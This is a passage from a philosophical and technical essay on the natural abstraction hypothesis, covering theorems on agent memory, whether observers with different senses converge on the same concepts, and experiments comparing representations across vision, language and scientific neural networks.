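To prove this, suppose first that d and d′ justify the same beliefs about W. The same play is then best after either, so remembering which one occurred would waste memory. If they justify different beliefs, some game requires the agent to tell them apart, so the memories have to differ. The agent's memory therefore distinguishes exactly the cases that matter for predicting W. Shalizi and Moore used the same rule to merge histories, with future readings in place of W.

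This works very well for the later state of a gas, because an optimal agent has to remember only what the data reveal about the gas's energy, particle number and volume, whichever varied set of games it might face.

The board example shows what the theorem leaves open. Suppose a player sees a random board. Then someone covers it and asks the player one question about it.

| Possible questions | Memories needed | Bits |
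|---|---|---|
| How many points is it worth to A? | 37 | 5.2 |
| How many points is it worth to A, or to B? | 361 | 8.5 |
| What color is any particular square? | 2³⁶ | 36 |

The theorem applies to the first row if W is A's score, but then somebody has chosen a W that already contains A's categories. It applies to the third row if W is the entire board, but then the agent, though as general as possible, has no abstraction because it remembers every square. Goals that arrive late lead to a short summary only if the world has one, as a gas does. The theorem shows that the agent has to keep what it might need, but the system and the possible games are inputs to the theorem.

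The theorem also implies little about concepts, because it determines which cases the memory distinguishes but not how the memory encodes them. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), an essay on when different goals favor the same summary, adds that the memory alone need not contain the agent's beliefs about W. Those beliefs can be built into the rest of the agent. For example, a driver who remembers only that the light was red already knows what red means.

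### Shared means and separate ends

Real agents have too little memory to keep everything they might need, so they must prioritize some questions. *Natural Abstraction* proves that if any goal is allowed, every way of sorting the states of the world into a fixed number of classes is the best one for some goal, so scarce memory doesn't by itself make agents agree.

Agents that want different outcomes can still agree on what to record if their actions have the same effects. One example in the essay amounts to a world with two dials, one with four positions and one with five. To get any outcome it wants, an agent must enter the position of either dial from memory, but entering the first dial's position fails 1 percent of the time. An agent whose memory has room for only four positions should record the first dial, which lets it succeed 99 percent of the time. If it recorded the second, it would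 have to confuse two positions and would succeed only 80 percent of the time. An agent with room for five should record the second dial and never fail.

The same choice is best for every goal here, which is the kind of convergence Wentworth needs. But the two dials are independent, so the summary made by the agent with slightly more memory has nothing in common with the other agent's. The essay describes the convergence it proves in general as an especially weak form of the hypothesis, and says stronger results would need more assumptions about the environment.

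One such assumption is instrumental convergence, the claim that many goals share the same means. A commenter under Harwood's essay suggested that the world has a small number of levers that control a lot of what happens in the long run. Anyone with long-term goals would want to control those levers, and so would need to understand them. This is plausible for energy, money and electricity. Wentworth expects it to hold even for an agent with a very unnatural goal, such as wanting particular atoms in exact positions. Such an agent would probably want a laboratory first. Wentworth grants that an agent could do without natural abstractions, for example by simulating the world at the quantum level, but he expects this to take enormous resources.

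The objection is that an agent has to represent its goals as well as the means to them. Another commenter under Soto's conversation with Wentworth pointed out that an agent with an unusual final goal still needs categories to describe that goal. The commenter gave the example of kosher animals, a category that someone outside the religious tradition would be unlikely to form. On the board, A and B share the cursor and the colors, but A also needs its halves to tell whether it is winning.

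Wentworth answers that people could probably understand even the squiggles once they paid attention to them. This is clearly right for kosher animals. An outsider can quickly learn that a kosher land animal must have split hooves and chew the cud, but this is easy because the outsider already knows what hooves and chewing are. The commenter replied that finding a pattern in one's own observations is a different task from working out someone else's concept, which may require first learning many simpler concepts that build on each other. For example, someone who has never heard of money would have to learn what it is before they could understand a mortgage.

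The same commenter thought the gas was a misleading example because it has one good summary and nothing between that summary and the molecules. Most environments contain a huge number of usable abstractions at many levels, and a limited agent learns only the few that help with what it is doing. General agents may all have the same *potential* instrumental goals, in that each could come to need any of these abstractions, but they will learn different ones if their actual instrumental goals differ.

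Wentworth can accept that, since he allows agents to use different items from the same list. But then the questions agents actually ask are a poor guide to what is on the list. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a more modest view, on which different systems arrive at the same abstraction when they face similar pressures in similar environments. The essay compares this to sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which had very different ancestors but look alike because they all had to swim fast after prey. A jellyfish lives in the same water but has a different shape because it mostly drifts.

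## Do observers with different senses end up with the same abstractions?

Sharks and dolphins hunt the same fish with different senses. A shark can detect the weak electric field around its prey, while a dolphin listens for the echoes of its clicks. If observers this different still form the same abstractions, it matters little that S, the set of distinctions an observer can access, depends on the observer's body.

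### Two cameras

Harwood imagines two systems that look at the same scene, one through a color camera and the other through an otherwise identical black-and-white one. They have the same goals and the same freedom to explore, but only the first ends up with a concept of blue. Harwood expects defenders of natural abstractions to dismiss this case because the concept is missing due to the camera, not the world. But he suspects that for any concept they name, he could build a system whose senses are too poor to form it. His extreme example is a deaf and blind person who has only a sense of smell.

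A commenter replied that real deaf-blind people can handle the same abstractions as everyone else. Some understand speech by the Tadoma method, in which they rest a hand on the speaker's face to feel the lips and jaw move and the throat vibrate. Helen Keller learned to speak even though she couldn't hear. The commenter thinks any general intelligence can work around the limits of its senses like this, as people did when they learned physics.

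This is a good reply for concepts like cup, staircase or three, because touch conveys shape and number just as well as sight does. It is weaker for blue. A deaf-blind person can learn that the sky is blue and that blue is closer to purple than to yellow, but only from people who can see. So the example shows that people can acquire abstractions from observers with other senses, but the hypothesis requires that they reach the same abstractions without being told.

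### Building better senses

The black-and-white system can also learn about blue by using colored filters, which let a black-and-white camera distinguish blue from red. In 1861, Thomas Sutton took three black-and-white photographs of a tartan ribbon for the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, through a red, a green and a blue filter. Projecting the three together, each through its own filter, produced a color picture.

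Soto and Wentworth arrived at a general version of this argument in their conversation. An observer starts with the distinctions in S. The laws of physics connect these to distinctions outside S, so an observer that works out the connections can build instruments to detect them. People can't see infrared, for example, but they can build a thermal camera. The observer then forms concepts that track the new distinctions almost as easily as if it sensed them directly. Extra distinctions are often useful, so capable observers keep adding them. Soto called the enlarged set S′ and thought it reasonable to expect two such observers to end up with similar versions of it, whatever senses they began with. Wentworth agreed. Soto allowed that the starting point might still have some influence, and he wanted more quantitative arguments.

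The history of physics offers some support for the idea that observers with different senses end up with the same abstractions. About 65 billion neutrinos from the sun pass through every square centimeter of a person's skin each second, and no known animal can feel them. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan uses 50,000 tons of water to detect about 15 of them a day.

Instruments can settle the disagreement between the two observers of the three rooms. The first observer reads all three copies of the coin flip, while the second reads room 1 and two comparisons. If the second installs sensors in rooms 2 and 3, and the first adds the two comparisons, both have the same five readings. Either could then lose any one reading and still know how the coin landed. The coin is therefore a natural latent for both in the general sense, but not in the strict sense, because a comparison alone reveals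 nothing about the coin.

But instruments only add to what an observer can distinguish. An observer with limited memory must still choose what to keep, and Harwood's two board-game players kept different things even though they had the same senses. Observers also need a reason to build a particular instrument. Nobody would make a piston out of whifnium, Jaynes's imaginary element, before discovering it, and there might always be another such element to find.

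A spectrometer would show both of Harwood's systems the whole visible spectrum, which runs from violet to red without a break. People call wavelengths from very roughly 450 to 495 nanometers blue, and Russian speakers use separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. With the instrument, the black-and-white system could detect all the light that people call blue and still have no reason to draw the boundaries of blue where people do.

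### Are natural abstractions discrete?

Wentworth responds to such cases by saying that natural abstractions are discrete, so agents differ only in which ones they use. The hypothesis therefore predicts that even among narrow agents, concepts will never vary along a continuum.

Color words and units of length seem to be spread in this way. Another commenter under Harwood's essay argued that distance is a natural abstraction but the meter is not, since other cultures have used yards and cubits. This fits the mathematics of natural latents, because a length in meters determines the length in yards and vice versa, so the two carry the same information.

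Some honeybees perform one dance for food within about 10 meters of the hive and another for food more than about 40 meters away. The commenter allows that the threshold where they switch may be specific to bees. Thresholds also discard information (knowing only whether something is hotter than 50 °C leaves out its exact temperature), so they generally fail the mediation condition.

The defender should therefore claim discreteness only for natural *variables*, not for the points at which people divide them. On this view, the spectrum of light that a surface reflects could be natural even though "blue" is not. That seems right, but it excludes many ordinary words, such as "warm" and "tall", which weakens the human-compatibility part of Wentworth's hypothesis.

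Wentworth's other argument is that an agent that avoided natural abstractions might need exponentially more computation, exponentially more data, or both. Writing down the full quantum state of just 300 two-state particles takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So nobody predicts when a pot of water will boil by simulating the water exactly.

Grouping observations also greatly reduces the data an agent needs. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, points out that raw observations almost never repeat, so an agent that doesn't group them can't learn what usually follows what. For example, a camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels can produce about 10³⁰ different images. If all were equally likely, someone who looked at one image a second for 80 years would have about one chance in 400 billion of seeing any image twice.

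Li also argues that an agent with limited power has to think in discrete symbols, because erasing one bit of memory at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat (k is Boltzmann's constant). But this minimum is too small to support that conclusion. At that minimum, a 20-watt brain could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, millions of times the number of signals that pass between its cells in that time.

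The arguments about computation and data are sound, but they show only that observers need some abstractions. They don't establish that just one set is feasible with limited computation and data. For example, a person who watches the lamp connected to the lottery drum can use a model that tracks only the gerrymandered count. That model needs very little computation or data, and it predicts the lamp as well as anything could.

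### What the translation theorem assumes

The best mathematical result on convergence is Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that makes X₁ and X₂ conditionally independent. If Alice's latent is natural, then it is a function of Bob's.

This has a short proof. Because Alice's latent is natural, it equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some function f₂(X₂). Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. They are also always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So each value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

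The theorem allows for small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it 1,000 more times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result.

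However, the theorem applies only where two agents already agree in their predictions about the same observables. Harwood's two systems can meet this condition for brightness, because the color system can calculate how bright each part of the scene is. If the brightness of two walls has a natural latent, such as how strongly the sun is shining, both systems' models will contain it. The theorem does not cover blue, which only one of them observes. The shark's electrical readings and the dolphin's echoes have no raw observables in common.

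The embedded-observer reply therefore has to supply the common observables itself. One could look for them by treating the observers as the two parts. Let X₁ be everything the shark senses at some moment and X₂ everything the dolphin senses. A quantity that each can recover from its own readings is then redundant across the two animals, and the position of the fish probably qualifies. But nothing guarantees that any such quantity exists other than a constant. In Rovelli's box, a constant is all that can be recovered from both the count for balls 1 to 10 and the count for balls 1 to 5 and 11 to 15. Whether different senses overlap enough depends on the actual world, so the theorem can't settle it.

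### An average observer

Soto's softer standard, which averages over observers, would still let us call abstractions "natural" even if observers differ. But he thought it wouldn't be much use if their abstractions were very different.

The world that cycles through a, b, c and d shows the problem. The first kind of observer has a light that is on in a and b, and the second kind has a light that is on in a and c. We can compare two summaries of today's state that each split the four microstates into halves, measuring how much information each gives about tomorrow's light.

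| Summary of today's state | First kind's light | Second kind's light | Average if 70% are the first kind | Average if 30% are the first kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ad or bc | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.7 bits | 0.3 bits |
| ac or bd | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.3 bits | 0.7 bits |

The first summary is more natural when 70 percent of observers are of the first kind, but the second is more natural when only 30 percent are, even though the laws of this world are the same in both cases. Which summary is more natural could therefore change just because one kind of observer had more offspring.

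We could count each *kind* of observer once, which gives a tie here, or give more weight to capable observers. But someone has to choose the weights, and critics would object to that choice as they did to the choice of variables. If one summary does at least as well as the other for every kind of observer, the weights make no difference and we don't need an average.

### Laws from the limits of observers

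In *Observer Theory*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram looks instead for features that all observers like us share, then tries to derive the laws of physics from them.

Wolfram treats observing as a kind of coarse-graining. One of his examples is a piston measuring the pressure of a gas. Each molecule that hits the piston dents its surface slightly. But the forces holding the piston together are much stronger than those from the gas molecules, so it moves as a single piece and responds to the total of the impacts. He thinks that, in general, the parts of an observer are more tightly coupled to each other than to what it observes.

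Wolfram puts most weight on two features of observers like us. We can do only a limited amount of computation, and we believe that we persist through time. According to Wolfram, many systems are computationally irreducible, so the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. A gas does far more computation than we can, so we can't follow its molecules and have to regard their motion as random. He considers this the origin of the second law of thermodynamics, and he argues that general relativity and quantum mechanics also follow from the two features. He starts from the "ruliad", the combined result of all possible computations. Since the ruliad contains everything, he concludes that anything specific about the world we perceive must come from the way we observe it.

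Limited computation is a promising way to define a class of observers for the embedded-observer reply. It applies to every physical observer, and its definition doesn't mention pressure or temperature. But it seems too general to determine which variables an observer will use. Wolfram says that irreducible systems always contain pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and that observers have to find them. The person watching the lottery lamp has limited computing power, presumably believes that they persist through time, and has found such a pocket. Likewise, a piston that lets oxygen through can be just as rigid as an ordinary one, but it responds to a different variable.

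Wolfram expects to derive more of the world we experience by assuming more features of observers, such as a belief in persistent objects or in free will. Each added feature would make the results more specific but would also restrict them to observers more like us.

### Neighbors in pictures and words

Researchers can test some of this with AI systems, because they can give the systems different senses and then examine their internal representations. Most recent experiments stem from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their internal representations converge on one statistical model of reality, whether they learned from pictures or text. Wentworth and Lorell cite that work as evidence that minds converge by default.

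A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. The axes differ between networks, so researchers can compare which inputs lie close together rather than the numbers themselves. The 2024 experiments used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, researchers found the 10 nearest pictures according to a vision network and the 10 captions nearest to its own caption according to a language network. The score is the fraction of the neighboring pictures whose captions are also among the neighboring captions, averaged over all the pairs. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

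Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with much larger collections. With 1,024 pairs, the vision network DINOv2 and the language network OpenLLaMA scored 0.135, or between one and two matching neighbors out of ten. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, which is still far above chance, but most items had no matching neighbor. Pairs of networks with the *same* kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more, so a larger collection doesn't eliminate agreement in general.

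In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a picture of a car may be any other car, and it will be the same one in both networks. In a large collection, the nearest neighbor in the vision network may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language network it may be a caption about the same model of car. Both are reasonable neighbors, but they don't match. When Koepke and colleagues let the neighborhood grow with the collection, so that it always contained the nearest 1 percent, the agreement stayed roughly constant. They conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organize the details differently. More detailed captions improved the agreement, but the gains leveled off at 100 to 250 words.

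This is a serious problem for a hypothesis that there is one shared representation of reality, but it is less serious for Wentworth's, which requires minds to agree only on short summaries.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measurements can make bigger networks seem more alike by chance. Bigger networks often represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for random data. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above what shuffling would normally produce.

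Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the overall arrangement of the points. The correction lowered its correlation with the language network's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on 10 nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are increasingly similar in which things they place near each other, but not in their overall layout.

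Koepke and colleagues reply that 10 neighbors out of 1,024 is about 1 percent of the collection, so this "local" agreement is about broad categories. Their results on larger collections support that reading. Either way, rough agreement about which things are alike remains after both corrections.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

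### Molecules and galaxies

Scientific data offer a better test, because physics determines more of their content. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that take different kinds of input. Some take a molecule as a line of text, such as CCO for ethanol, and others take the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. The two types represented small molecules more similarly than the vision and language networks of 2024 had represented pictures and their captions. Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately also had representations closer to those of the best model.

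However, the line of text contains most of the information about these small molecules, including their approximate shape. The two formats are therefore closer to two ways of writing the same information than to two different senses. The training data also had a strong influence. On familiar kinds of material, models of different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than models of the same design trained on different datasets.

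Nearly all the models performed poorly on large molecules unlike any in their training data, but their representations were very similar because they left out the same information. Observers can therefore agree because they have all missed the same thing, as well as because they have all found it.

The same caution applies to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which reports that untrained language models, whose settings are still random, have a CKA similarity of 0.864, while trained ones have only 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and shared data statistics, rather than to a common model of reality. But untrained networks may resemble each other because they have learned nothing, and network size can inflate CKA. Still, the result shows that networks can be highly similar without having learned the same thing about the world.

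A study in astronomy comes closer to the case of the shark and the dolphin. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared different observations of the same galaxies: visible-light images from ground-based telescopes, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength but not its appearance. They gave the images to networks trained mostly on everyday photographs or on photographs and text, and the spectra to a network trained only on spectra.

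First, they measured how much each image network's representations revealed about a galaxy's mass, star formation rate, and redshift, which indicates its distance. Networks whose representations revealed more also matched the spectrum network more closely on which galaxies were neighbors. This trend held across 18,600 galaxies, with about a 1 percent probability of arising by chance. It also appeared in comparisons between visible and infrared images. The agreement scores included Gröger and colleagues' correction. As in their work, agreement on the overall layout showed little or no such trend.

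Borrell and colleagues then took 21 pairs of image networks and deleted the parts of their representations that encoded mass, star formation and distance. Agreement fell in every pair, but deleting random parts of the same size did not reduce it. So at least some of the agreement is about these three properties, which belong to the galaxies rather than the instruments.

One exception was the DINOv3 family of networks, where agreement rose with size in only 9 of 27 comparisons. Better networks could also agree more than worse ones and still not agree on very much. Even so, the trend is the best evidence so far that observers with different senses find some of the same variables.

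### Is it the world or the data?

People made most of the data in these experiments, which could explain why the networks agree. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that most of the language models it compares learned from overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia articles. It offers some evidence that shared data isn't the whole explanation. For example, vision and language models agree even though their training data barely overlap directly. But it also acknowledges that fully separating the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world remains an open problem.

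Agreement between pictures and captions can't show whether observers with different senses end up with the same abstractions, because a person chose what to photograph and a sighted person usually looked at the picture before writing the caption. A language network therefore learns about blue as a deaf-blind reader does, from people who have seen it.

The galaxy results are harder to explain away, because several of the image networks were trained on a collection of photographs that has no category for galaxies, and the one family trained extensively on galaxies did not stand out from the rest. But people still designed the telescopes, selected the galaxies, and chose which wavelengths to display as red, green and blue.

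To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to remove the human contribution while leaving the world as it is. For example, researchers could record one forest with cameras, another with microphones and a third with ground-vibration sensors, then train a separate network on each set of raw recordings, with no captions and no one selecting the interesting moments. They would then record a new forest with all three types of sensor at once and check whether the networks represented the same moments as similar. They would need to compare moments from the same time of day, so that the difference between day and night didn't account for all the agreement.

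If the world causes the agreement, the networks should agree well above the level for shuffled recordings or untrained networks, and should agree more as they get better at predicting their own sensor readings. If human data cause it, most of the agreement should disappear.

A second experiment could use the same set of sensors but change the simulated world. In a gas whose collisions scramble everything except a few conserved quantities, networks with different sensors should converge on those quantities. There is much less reason to expect convergence in a world where a thousand balls on a narrow track keep a thousand separate velocities. If the networks agreed equally well in both worlds, the agreement would have to come from something other than the dynamics.

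People would still have chosen the sensors in both experiments. Cameras and microphones respond to light and sound much as eyes and ears do, so researchers should also try sensors that combine randomly chosen measurements from distant places. If networks with these sensors found the same variables too, the result would cover a much wider class of observers.
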